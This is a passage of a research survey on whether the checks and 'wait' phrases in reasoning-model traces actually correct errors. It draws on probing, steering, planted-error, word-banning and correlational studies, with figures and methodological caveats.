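Activations can also show which steps the answer needs. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed sentences from the traces of five reasoning models as long as the remaining text still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts and was something the model might plausibly have written. They then trained a probe to distinguish the sentences they had to keep from those they could drop.

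The probe was right at least 80% of the time on a balanced set, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the question and the trace but not the activations, was right at most 60% of the time. The probe used only the activations for the sentence it was judging, which reflect the text up to that point, so it could often identify a necessary sentence before the model had written the sentences that depend on it. When the researchers showed the model the sentence without the earlier text, the probe's accuracy fell by 10 to 20 points.

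Gemini also did badly when it ranked sentences for removal. Its rankings left 31–43% of the sentences in place, while removal in random order left 22–33%. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that models can rarely pick out the consequential paragraphs of a correct response by reading it.

However, Nikankin and colleagues excluded the checks that matter most here. They cut each trace at the earliest point from which the model could reliably give the right answer, because they considered later text, such as verification, trivially removable. They also used only traces that ended in a right answer. Their results therefore show that activations contain more information than the text about which steps lead to an answer, but the probe was never tested on checks that came after an answer. The researchers also left many of the less clear-cut sentences unlabelled, so the probe was trained on clear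 cases.

### Switching the use of a written check

Even if a check contains sound work, the model may not use it. Zhao and colleagues looked for a direction in the activations that controls whether a model uses a step. They took steps with a True-Thinking Score of at least 0.9 and steps with a score of zero, recorded the activations at the last token of each, and subtracted one average from the other:

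v = mean(activations of high-scoring steps) − mean(activations of zero-scoring steps)

Adding v to every token of a step at one layer should make the model use that step more, and subtracting v should make the model use it less.

They tested both effects with altered steps. Suppose a model has correctly worked out 408, and the experimenters insert the false sentence "340 + 68 = 411". The engagement test covers cases where the model still answers 408. The experimenters add v to the false sentence, and if the answer becomes wrong, they take this as a sign that the model has started to use the sentence. The disengagement test covers cases where the false sentence already misleads the model. They subtract v, and if the answer returns to 408, they take this as a sign that the model has stopped using the sentence.

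The table compares how often adding v at the most effective layer flipped the answer with how often adding a random vector of the same length did. Zhao and colleagues extracted v from AMC problems, so neither problem set in the table was used to extract it. The Qwen and Llama models had been trained on R1's outputs.

| Model and problems | Engagement, v | Engagement, random | Disengagement, v | Disengagement, random |
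|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Qwen 7B, AIME | 55.5% | 1.5% | 53.6% | 21.4% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Llama 8B, AIME | 38.0% | 2.5% | 47.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, MATH | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |
| Nemotron 1.5B, AIME | 39.0% | 6.5% | 91.2% | 76.5% |

The steering results differ from those of random vectors much more in the engagement test than in the disengagement test. Random vectors often worked nearly as well for disengagement, probably because almost any disturbance can make a false sentence harder to use. But the engagement test counts any wrong answer. An answer of 411 would suggest that the model had followed the altered sentence, while 97 might only mean that steering had damaged its reasoning.

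Changes in attention support the idea that v affects how the model uses a step. Adding v increased the model's attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting v reduced it by 32.3%.

In the most relevant experiment, Zhao and colleagues used the decorative checks mentioned earlier, which the model had ignored. They altered the numbers in the text before each check but left the check's correct working intact, then kept the cases in which the model followed the altered numbers and answered wrongly. Adding v to the check's tokens at the best layer recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases. That layer was also among the most effective in the other tests.

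So a model can ignore a valid check, and changing its activations can make it use the same text. In those cases, the text already contained enough information to correct the error. It is less clear how much of the 51% is specific to v, because Zhao and colleagues report no rate for random vectors in this experiment. In the disengagement tests above, random vectors alone corrected 21% to 77% of wrong answers.

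The result also doesn't show that checks have no effect without steering. The experimenters selected only cases in which the model had ignored a correct check, so its accuracy before steering was zero by design. They had also inserted the errors after the model wrote the trace. In the original trace, the check may have agreed with the earlier working, in which case ignoring it would have done no harm. It is not known how often models ignore a correct check of their own errors.

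### Separating the word from the doubt

If the phrase and the check are different things, they may also have different causes inside the network. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied an 8-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces. They broke down its activations into 32,768 features, directions that tend to become active in particular kinds of text. They estimated how much each feature raised or lowered the probability of "wait" just before the model wrote it, then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

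Strengthening the features that made "wait" more likely often produced only "WaitWait" and similar repetition, and weakening them made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features simply produce the word. Strengthening some features that made "wait" less likely had more varied effects, such as making the model return to its first approach or express uncertainty. These observations came from a single prompt about prime numbers. In a larger test on 100 mathematics problems, strengthening any of four features lengthened the typical response by 21% to 45%. Accuracy was 81% before the change. It stayed between 79% and 84% for three of the features and fell to 61% for the fourth, the only one that made "wait" more likely.

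Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a direction more closely linked to detecting errors. They compared activations from runs in which a model had silently recovered from an arithmetic error with those from ordinary runs. Adding the difference helped models find mistakes in solutions they were given, and subtracting it made them worse at this. The gains were small. On one set of reasoning tasks, steering raised the share of flawed solutions that Qwen3-4B correctly identified from 52% to 56%. It also led the model to reject some sound solutions, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to reject any solution.

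One of their examples shows why a written recomputation is not always enough. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces had to find the mistake in a solution that gave 7 + 2 + 20 as 30. Without steering, it wrote "Wait, is there any step that might have an error?", redid the calculation and repeated that 9 + 20 is 30. With steering, it also redid the sum, but got 29 and identified the error.

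## Planting errors, forcing the phrase and banning it

Models make errors at unpredictable points, so researchers studying how models correct them must first find them. To avoid this search, a researcher can plant an error by changing a right result to a wrong one, then let the model continue and see whether it still reaches the right answer. Every check then starts from a wrong result, so the share of planted errors that the model corrects is a catch rate.

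### The same error in two places

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave models the same error in two different places. If the question is 1 + 1, the wrong answer 3 appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continues. In the printed example, the model explains to the user that 1 + 1 is 2, but when the 3 is in its own response it simply stops. Tsui measures the difference as a blind spot:

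blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the response / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 20% of those in its own response has a blind spot of 67%. The errors came in three levels of difficulty:

| Set | Error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | A wrong answer to a trivial question, such as a number that is off by one | 286 |
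| GSM8K-SC | A reasoning error that GPT-4.1 wrote into the solution of a word problem | 1,313 |
| PRM800K-SC | A genuine error in a solution written by a language model | 448 |

Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The models could correct the same errors when a user appeared to have made them, so lack of knowledge can't explain the blind spot. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

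Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The table shows how often four models and their reasoning versions recovered from errors in their own responses, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | No addition | "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
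| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

This is strong evidence that "Wait" can trigger a successful correction. However, every answer before "Wait" in this test was wrong, so the test does not show how often the word would lead a model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

Reasoning models had a small blind spot or even a negative one. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's traces recovered from 91.6% of the word-problem errors in its own response and 88.9% of those in the user's message. A model can also have a small blind spot because it misses many errors in both places. The 8-billion-parameter version had a blind spot of only 0.5% on PRM800K-SC, where it missed about half the errors in each place. But on the trivial questions, it recovered from 90.6% of the errors in the user's message and only 46.2% of those in its own response.

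Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. The typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however" in several collections of ordinary training examples, but 30 in one collection of reasoning traces and 170 in another. When Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces, its blind spot shrank by 76%. More than 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than more mathematics.

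Tsui also looked for the blind spot in the activations of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Tsui took the activations for errors in the response, subtracted those for the same errors in the user's message, and averaged the differences to get a direction that reflects whose turn the error is in. Shifting the activations at the end of an error towards the "user" side made both models correct more errors, and the effect grew as the shift increased from one to three units. Adding "Wait" also led to many corrections, but it moved the activations less than a tenth of a unit along this direction. The word therefore seems to work mostly through another mechanism, which Tsui has not identified.

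### Altered results at the end of a trace

A reasoning model can also accept a wrong result even when the working is correct. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) call this "compromising thought" in *Process or Result?*. They took a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 had correctly multiplied 38,697,082 by 4,133,991, changed one digit of the product stated in the trace, and left the working intact. They then asked the question again and included the altered ending as "your previous thought".

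R1 redid the multiplication. Its last step was 159,973,350,017,180 + 38,697,082, which equals 159,973,388,714,262, but R1 wrote 159,973,389,714,262, the altered product. A reader would see a full recomputation that agreed with the earlier result, but the last sum was wrong in only the digit the researchers had changed.

Cui and colleagues score each answer by

r = D / (2D − M)

where D is the number of digits they altered and M the number of altered digits that the model adopted. A model that resists scores 0.5 and one that adopts every altered digit scores 1. On six word problems with one altered digit each, R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao averaged 1.00, o1 averaged 0.67 and o3-mini 0.50. With a single altered digit, an average of 0.67 means that o1 adopted the error in a third of the cases.

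Warnings did not always help. When the prompt stated that the previous thought was wrong and told the model to ignore it, R1 still scored 0.83, which means it adopted two-thirds of the errors. When the researchers also made its response begin with "My previous thinking is incorrect", it adopted none. On long multiplications, though, the same opening raised R1's score from 0.75 to 1.08. (An average can exceed 1 because the most garbled answers score 2.)

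These samples are very small, and the models date from early 2025. The altered text was also in the user's message, and Tsui's models corrected errors more readily there. The results probably differ partly because it is easy to see that 1 + 1 is not 3, while finding one wrong digit in a 15-digit product takes a long calculation.

### Planted errors and a model's own

Measuring how often models catch planted errors is useful only if models treat planted errors much as they treat their own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, presented at ICLR 2026, found a large difference in how models treat the two. They wanted to teach self-correction without reinforcement learning, so they trained three small models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4 × 4 Sudokus. A fifth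 of the solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the right step. They trained the models to predict those words and the correction, but not the error.

Accuracy on multiplication was less than 5 percentage points higher than for models trained only on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it was about 10 points higher for two models and no higher for the third. To see why, Wu and colleagues cut solutions off right after an error and let the trained models continue. Some of the errors were planted, and others came from the models trained on clean solutions. The table shows how often the next step was "Ah! I made a mistake".

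| Model and task | After a planted error | After a model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Models often noticed an error but failed to correct it. In the last row, Qwen noticed 78% of the models' errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the planted ones. Wu and colleagues report that models which noticed an error without correcting it almost always wrote the same wrong step again, though their count for this row is lower, at 25% of the uncorrected errors. These are clear cases of a phrase correctly announcing a mistake with no correction after it. The test may have missed some corrections, since it counted only those immediately after the error.

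Wu and colleagues modelled the planted errors on real ones, and the wrong numbers were realistic. When they drew 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 real mistakes, at least one draw matched the mistake exactly in 95% to 99% of cases. The planted errors differed from real ones in where they appeared. The researchers placed them at random, mostly at steps that the model would have got right, whereas a model makes its own errors at steps where it assigns a high probability to the wrong result.

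An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 90% of a model's sums are easy and it gets 99.9% of them right, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 40% right. It checks a sum by doing it again, with the same chances of success. If a researcher plants errors at random, the model corrects 0.9 × 99.9% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 94%, of them. The same check corrects only about 41% of the model's own errors, because nearly all of them occur in hard sums. In practice the gap may be wider, because a model that has just written a wrong sum may be more likely to repeat the error.

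Tsui also took real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and put them in the user's message. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Because these errors had already escaped correction once, a low rate is expected, and it is only a lower limit on how many the models could have caught. Still, both studies suggest that catch rates for planted errors are too high to use as estimates for ordinary traces. The genuine errors in PRM800K-SC do not solve this problem, because other models made them.

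### Forcing the phrase

Forcing a "Wait" became well known in January 2025 with *s1*, in which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model generated the marker that ends a trace, they replaced it with "Wait". In their example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", skips a letter and gets two. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, spells out the word and gets three.

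With this method, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, which is two more problems out of 30. The model also solved two more of the 500 problems in MATH-500 and six more of the 198 questions in GPQA-Diamond. The gains levelled off after about six forced "Waits", and forcing too many could make the model repeat itself in a loop.

Muennighoff and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of tokens and found a steady rise. Wu (2025, a different Wu) found in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* that most of this rise came from the other half of the method, which cuts traces short. Any model does badly when it has to answer after 500 tokens and improves as the limit approaches the length it would have used anyway, whether or not "Wait" helps.

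To test the word itself, Wu let four models finish their answers to AIME 2024 problems and then added "Wait" twice:

| Model | Right at first | Right after two "Waits" | Answers unchanged by the first "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.3% | 15.6% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15.6% | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 32B trained on R1's traces | 77.8% | 77.8% | 98.9% |

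The reasoning model, in the last row, almost never changed its answer. After the second "Wait", 55.6% of its responses repeated the previous one word for word. The other models improved a little. Wu also found that s1 could switch between right and wrong answers. It solved one problem after the first "Wait", then got it wrong after the second, when it solved a different one. Someone who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell when to stop adding "Wait".

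A newer model gave a similar result. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to finish its reasoning within about 4,000 tokens, then discarded the model's final answer and made it continue from "Wait". The model used more tokens but did not recover the accuracy gains that longer reasoning normally brings.

These results are compatible with Tsui's 89.3%, because Tsui's models were mostly continuing from a mistake they had not yet checked. A reasoning model that is about to stop has usually checked its answer several times, so the remaining errors are ones its checks have already missed, and one more "Wait" helps much less.

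### Banning the phrases

A language model chooses each token from a list of probabilities, so setting a word's probability to almost zero stops the model from writing it. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this with a method they call NoWait. They banned words that QwQ-32B often used in its traces, such as "wait", "hmm", "check" and "verify", but also ordinary words such as "but", "another", "now" and "any". The table shows accuracy before and after the ban.

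| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% | 73.3% → 71.3% | 66.7% → 68.0% | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% | 70.0% → 69.3% | 59.3% → 62.7% | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% | 81.3% → 83.3% | 66.7% → 64.4% | 13–16% |

The abstract reports token reductions of "up to 27%–51%" across five families of models, but the largest reductions came on questions about images. On those questions, two models wrote 21% to 60% fewer tokens and lost accuracy on all four sets, by as much as 7.25 points. On text questions, accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Most of the changes on AIME are too small to interpret, since each model answered 30 problems five times and a change of 2 points is three answers out of 150.

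Scores fell more for smaller models. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of larger models, lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang and colleagues think that such models depend on the wording of the traces they learned from, whereas models trained by reinforcement learning do not. Size could also explain the difference, because the model trained by reinforcement learning was the largest.

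In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025; not the team that compiled the word list) tried a narrower ban. It targeted "self-affirmation reflections", passages in which a model rechecks correct work and confirms it. They noticed that models tend to be less certain about the first word of these passages than about that of other reflections, and might equally have moved on to the next step at that point. They therefore blocked "wait" only when its probability was below a threshold.

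With the best threshold for each of five reasoning models, traces became 8.4% to 18.7% shorter and average accuracy changed by less than one point. Liu and colleagues chose those thresholds using results on the same test problems, so the method looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. At the highest threshold, 0.9, the ban also removed many confident "waits", and all five models scored 1.6 to 4.1 points lower on AIME 2024. The same threshold made little difference on easier problems. Confident "waits" may lead to useful checks more often on hard problems, which would explain this pattern, but the drops are small enough that chance may account for part of them.

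### A ban with results in both directions

Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, included a control that the other studies lack. They banned two models trained on R1's traces, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, from using words that often begin reflective sentences. As the control, they banned arbitrary words such as "near", "large" and "result" in a separate run. The table shows how often the first answer was right. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects.

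| Model and test | No ban | Reflective words banned | Arbitrary words banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 7.3% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.1% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.8% |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.8% |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.0% |

On AIME, banning reflective words lowered the smaller model's score from 15.1% to 10.1% and slightly raised the larger model's. Banning arbitrary words lowered the smaller model's score even more, so much of the drop may come from forcing the model into unusual wording rather than from losing its checks. The list of reflective words also included "I", "we", "let" and "using", which a model needs for far more than checking.

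The gains are just as hard to interpret, because Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. When Liu and colleagues allowed the same two models about 32,000 tokens on the same AIME problems, the models averaged 16,416 and 13,782 tokens and got 31.7% and 50.8% right. A limit of 4,096 must have cut off many traces before they reached an answer. Under such a limit, a ban can raise accuracy just by shortening traces so that more of them finish. The smaller model's MMLU-Pro score, which is below the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten options, also suggests that many responses never reached a usable answer.

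Yu and colleagues also gave each model up to 16 attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. By this measure, the ban raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME from 48.1% to 58.8%, and the smaller model's from 35.3% to 36.3%. The ban seems to have made the larger model's attempts more varied, or more likely to finish, without making its first answer much better.

The most useful finding for judging checks is that they continued under the ban. GPT-5.4-mini classified responses as reflective if the model had verified or reconsidered anything. On GSM8K, almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's reflective responses stayed reflective when the phrases were banned. In one response, the model used no banned words but wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem, and replaced 170 with the right answer, 350.

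Asking the model to avoid the words had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K, this instruction removed reflection from many responses, but on MMLU-Pro it sometimes made "wait" more frequent. So a model can keep checking its work without the words, and can still use them when checking is discouraged.

### Stopping the check instead of the word

In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, a small classifier detects sentences that begin a recheck. For each one, the system looks up the 30 most similar rechecks in the collection of about 10,000 mentioned earlier. If more than 80% of those only confirmed what the model already had, the system inserts a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking, let me proceed to the next step." Otherwise the recheck goes ahead.

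The researchers compared this selective method with one that stops every recheck the classifier finds. The table gives averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy, no change | Accuracy, all stopped | Accuracy, selective | Tokens saved, all stopped | Tokens saved, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 80.95% | 79.56% | 81.43% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.66% | 64.21% | 65.78% | 11.0% | 7.8% |
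| QwQ-32B | 82.91% | 81.21% | 83.48% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

The selective method saved at most 16.8%. In the abstract, the figure given for this method is up to 20.3%, but that result came from stopping every recheck, with Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

Stopping every recheck lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in all three models. This is better evidence that checks affect accuracy than any result from banning words, because it removed the checking itself and not just the phrase that announces it. The selective method recovered most or all of the loss while keeping about 70% of the savings, which suggests that a record of similar past checks helps predict which ones matter. Part of the loss may come from the inserted sentence, which also says that the result is fine and could make the model keep a wrong one.

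The wording of that sentence mattered a lot. After the weaker "No need to check", a model might write "Wait, but let me check" and start again, sometimes several times in a row.

### Why a harmless ban does not make checks useless

The evidence above suggests that accuracy stays the same when "wait" is banned because the models keep checking, not because the checks have no value. Wang and colleagues describe a case from Qwen3-32B. Without the ban, the model derived essentially the same algebra five times. With it, the model discarded a false solution and then substituted its answer into both original equations, which is a sound and much shorter check. In this case, the ban removed the repetition but not the step that could have exposed an error.

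Even if a ban stopped some checks, accuracy might not change, because the ban would prevent new errors as well as corrections. In the earlier example of 1,000 checks, the two cancelled out when checking turned 2% of right answers wrong, rather than 1%.

Small effects are also hard to detect. The checks in the original version of that example raised accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. If a model gets about 70% of its answers right, a researcher would need roughly 40,000 independent answers with the ban and as many without it to reliably detect an effect of that size. The AIME tests used 150 answers with the ban and 150 without it, all from repeated attempts at the same 30 problems.

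The opposite mistake is possible too. A ban that lowers accuracy does not prove that the checks were useful, as the arbitrary words show.

Combining two of these methods would give a clearer answer. A researcher could take traces containing a model's own errors, cut each one just after the error, and let the model continue with and without the ban. If the catch rate stayed the same, the phrases would be unnecessary for correction, even if the average score changed. If it fell by more than it did under a ban on arbitrary words, the phrases would be helping the model correct errors. Running the same test from right answers would show how many of them the checks turn wrong. None of the studies described here did this.

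## Whether more checking goes with more correct answers

If checks correct errors, we might expect traces with more checks to end in the right answer more often. Researchers can test this by comparing traces a model has already written. But hard questions may cause both more checks and more errors, so a simple comparison can make useful checks look harmful.

### How difficulty distorts the comparison

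Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at an easy question and 100 at a hard one, and checks its work more often on the hard one. The table shows how many attempts end in the right answer (the numbers are invented):

| Question | With a check | Without a check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 19 of 20 (95%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Hard | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Both together | 51 of 100 (51%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

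Attempts with a check are correct more often on each question, but much less often overall, because most of them are attempts at the hard question.

Difficulty can also make checks look more useful than they are. The models that Kang and colleagues studied, for example, returned to their answers more often on easier problems. *Self-Verification Dilemma* found that the share of reflective lines in a trace does not reliably follow difficulty. But hard problems tend to produce longer traces, so even a constant share means they contain more reflective lines.

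Comparing several attempts by one model at the same question controls for differences between questions. However, the model may still produce expressions of doubt because an attempt is already going badly.

### Doubt and correction in 15,282 traces

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, using 15 open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The six sets of questions covered logic, mathematics and general knowledge, and three of them included images. GPT-4o read each of 15,282 traces and recorded which of nine behaviours it contained. For each behaviour b, they then calculated

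lift(b) = P(right answer | b present) − P(right answer | b absent)

To reduce the effect of difficulty, they also had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times and compared attempts at the same problem. The table gives the results for four of the behaviours. Its first two columns show how often each behaviour appeared in MATH-500 traces, and the lift is calculated over all the text-only questions.

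| Behaviour | Reasoning models | Ordinary models | Lift, in points | Same problem, Qwen3-4B with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Considering alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Confidence that matches the reasoning | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |

Across the six sets of questions, the reasoning models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as the ordinary ones, but these expressions were, if anything, more common with wrong answers. When Nyandwi and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, this negative association disappeared for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, which suggests that the difficulty of the problems had caused much of it. For the ordinary version, it remained at −9.4 points.

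In this scheme, "wait" and "actually" are typical of self-correction, which went with right answers, so these results do not show that "wait" is a bad sign. "I'm not sure" and "maybe" are typical of uncertainty, and "Let me double-check" is one of the examples for well-matched confidence. The scheme has no label for checking itself, and a trace in which the model rechecked a wrong result and kept it would not count as containing a self-correction. The lift for self-correction therefore leaves out failed checks, as the figures from Lee and colleagues did.

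GPT-4o also saw the right answer while labelling, which may have made it more likely to call a revision a correction when the trace ended correctly. The label for confidence that matches the reasoning seems to depend especially on the outcome. It should also fit a model that hesitates over weak reasoning and then gets the answer wrong, but GPT-4o applied it to only 0.6% of the wrong text-only traces. Nyandwi and colleagues point out that the label was also rare in right answers reached by bad reasoning (3.4%), so it reflects more than the final answer.

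The +26.7 points for self-correction seem to contradict d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, who found that attempts with a change of course did worse than other attempts at the same problem. They used a smaller model, a tight token limit and a broader definition of a change, which may explain the difference. Whether self-correction goes with more or fewer correct answers seems to depend on the model and on what counts as a correction.

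Self-correction was most strongly linked to right answers in traces where GPT-4o had found a fault, with a 39-point higher chance of a right answer when the model corrected itself. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8% of traces with a fault, compared with 17.8% for ordinary models. On a set of logic questions, reasoning models did so in only 11.1% of such traces, compared with 24.5% for ordinary models. These "recovery" rates include lucky guesses that involved no correction, because the list of faults contains "right answer with wrong reasoning".

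The association was weaker in a larger model. In Qwen's models for questions with images, the lift for self-correction fell from 30.0 points at 2 billion parameters to 5.9 at 32 billion, although the larger model corrected itself in 61.3% of its responses. Seven leading commercial and open models showed a similar pattern on GPQA-Diamond, with a lift of +14.1 for self-correction and −23.2 for uncertainty. GPT-4o read only these models' visible responses, so the figures are weak evidence about their hidden traces.

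Nyandwi and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on MATH-500 and from 58.4% to 46.3% on the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro. Difficulty cannot explain these drops, because the questions were the same. But the researchers asked for doubts and caveats, not recomputation, and their instruction also changed other features of the traces.

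### Longer traces that follow the same plan

Checks make traces longer, so their benefit might also show up as higher accuracy in longer traces. In freely sampled traces from Qwen3-4B, however, the correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, attribute this to the model writing more on attempts that are going badly, though the correlation alone might suggest that the model thinks too much.

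To remove this effect, they sampled 25 models many times on the same questions and paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched, with the numbers hidden. The difference in accuracy is

Δ = (W − L) / N

where N is the number of pairs, W the number in which only the longer trace is right, and L the number in which only the shorter one is right. On MATH-500 they found:

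| Models | Δ, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces | +1.9 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 13 reasoning models from other developers | −0.5 | −1.0 to 0.0 |
| 5 ordinary models | +0.4 | −1.6 to 2.3 |

For the 13 reasoning models, the extra text made almost no difference. On the easier GSM8K problems, longer traces helped some ordinary models, by 7.9 points in one case. Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the judging of the MATH-500 plans and gave similar results for both groups of reasoning models.

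Another model, which was not told which trace was correct, then labelled what the longer trace in each pair had added. Elaboration and restatement were about as common when the longer trace was correct as when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was correct, both in DeepSeek's models and in the other reasoning models. In DeepSeek's models, substituting values back was also more common in those cases.

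Such a difference can exist even when the average is zero. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, only the longer trace is correct in 20 and only the shorter one is correct in another 20, so Δ is zero. If the extra text contains a check in 15 of the first 20 pairs but only 8 of the second 20, checking is correlated with correctness even though length is not. This doesn't show that checking causes correct answers, since an attempt that is going well may also give the model more results worth checking.

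The design probably excludes some of the most useful checks. If a check leads the model to abandon its method, the two traces no longer follow the same plan, so the study drops the pair. The correction in the earlier problem about the binary digits of 66666 came from such a change of method. Wang and Reid therefore mostly measured checks that work within one approach, such as catching arithmetic slips.

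Their results fit those of Nyandwi and colleagues fairly well. When the question or the plan is the same, expressions of doubt and extra length reveal little about whether an answer is right, while testing or revising a result reveals more. Reasoning training makes traces longer and makes both doubt and revision more common, so a reader can't infer from a long, hesitant trace that the model has corrected anything.

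*Reflective Recovery* (2026) compared two trained models on AIME 2024 problems. Both wrote "let me verify" and "let me double-check" about equally often. The model trained to recover from mistakes wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. These counts are weak evidence of better checking, because a model that makes more mistakes can also admit more of them.

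### When an imperfect check helps

Since models miss many errors and sometimes reject correct work, it is worth asking how good a check must be to improve accuracy at all. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, answer this for a deliberately simple model of reasoning. (They are not the Yu and colleagues who banned reflective words.)

In their model, a problem takes n steps, and one accepted wrong step makes the final answer wrong. After proposing a step, the solver checks it. If the check rejects the step, the solver discards it and tries again from the same point. Three probabilities describe the solver:

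- μ is the chance that a proposed step is right
- e₋ is the chance that the check rejects a right step
- e₊ is the chance that the check accepts a wrong step

Without checks, the chance of a right answer is μⁿ. With checks, and no limit on the number of attempts, it is

[ μ(1 − e₋) / ( μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊ ) ]ⁿ

The fraction is the share of accepted steps that are right. It is at least as large as μ exactly when

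e₋ + e₊ ≤ 1

By the theorem, checking helps if the solver is more likely to reject a wrong step than a right one. A check that rejects steps at random, regardless of whether they are right, gives e₋ + e₊ = 1 and has no effect.

The expected number of attempts needed to reach a right answer is

n / ( μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊ )

For a problem with 10 steps and μ = 0.9, these formulas give:

| Right steps rejected (e₋) | Wrong steps accepted (e₊) | Right answers | Expected attempts |
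|---|---|---|---|
| No check | No check | 35% | 10 |
| 10% | 80% | 39% | 11.2 |
| 20% | 30% | 66% | 13.3 |
| 60% | 60% | 21% | 23.8 |

Even the check in the second row, which misses four errors in five, is slightly better than none.

This is more favorable to checking than the earlier example of 1,000 checks, because rejecting a right step only leads to another attempt instead of spoiling the answer, and the new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. With real models, the new attempt is often less likely to succeed. For example, the models that Wu and colleagues trained repeated errors they had just identified. Yu and colleagues show that if a rejected attempt indicates that the model is more likely to fail at that step, e₋ has to be lower for checking to help.

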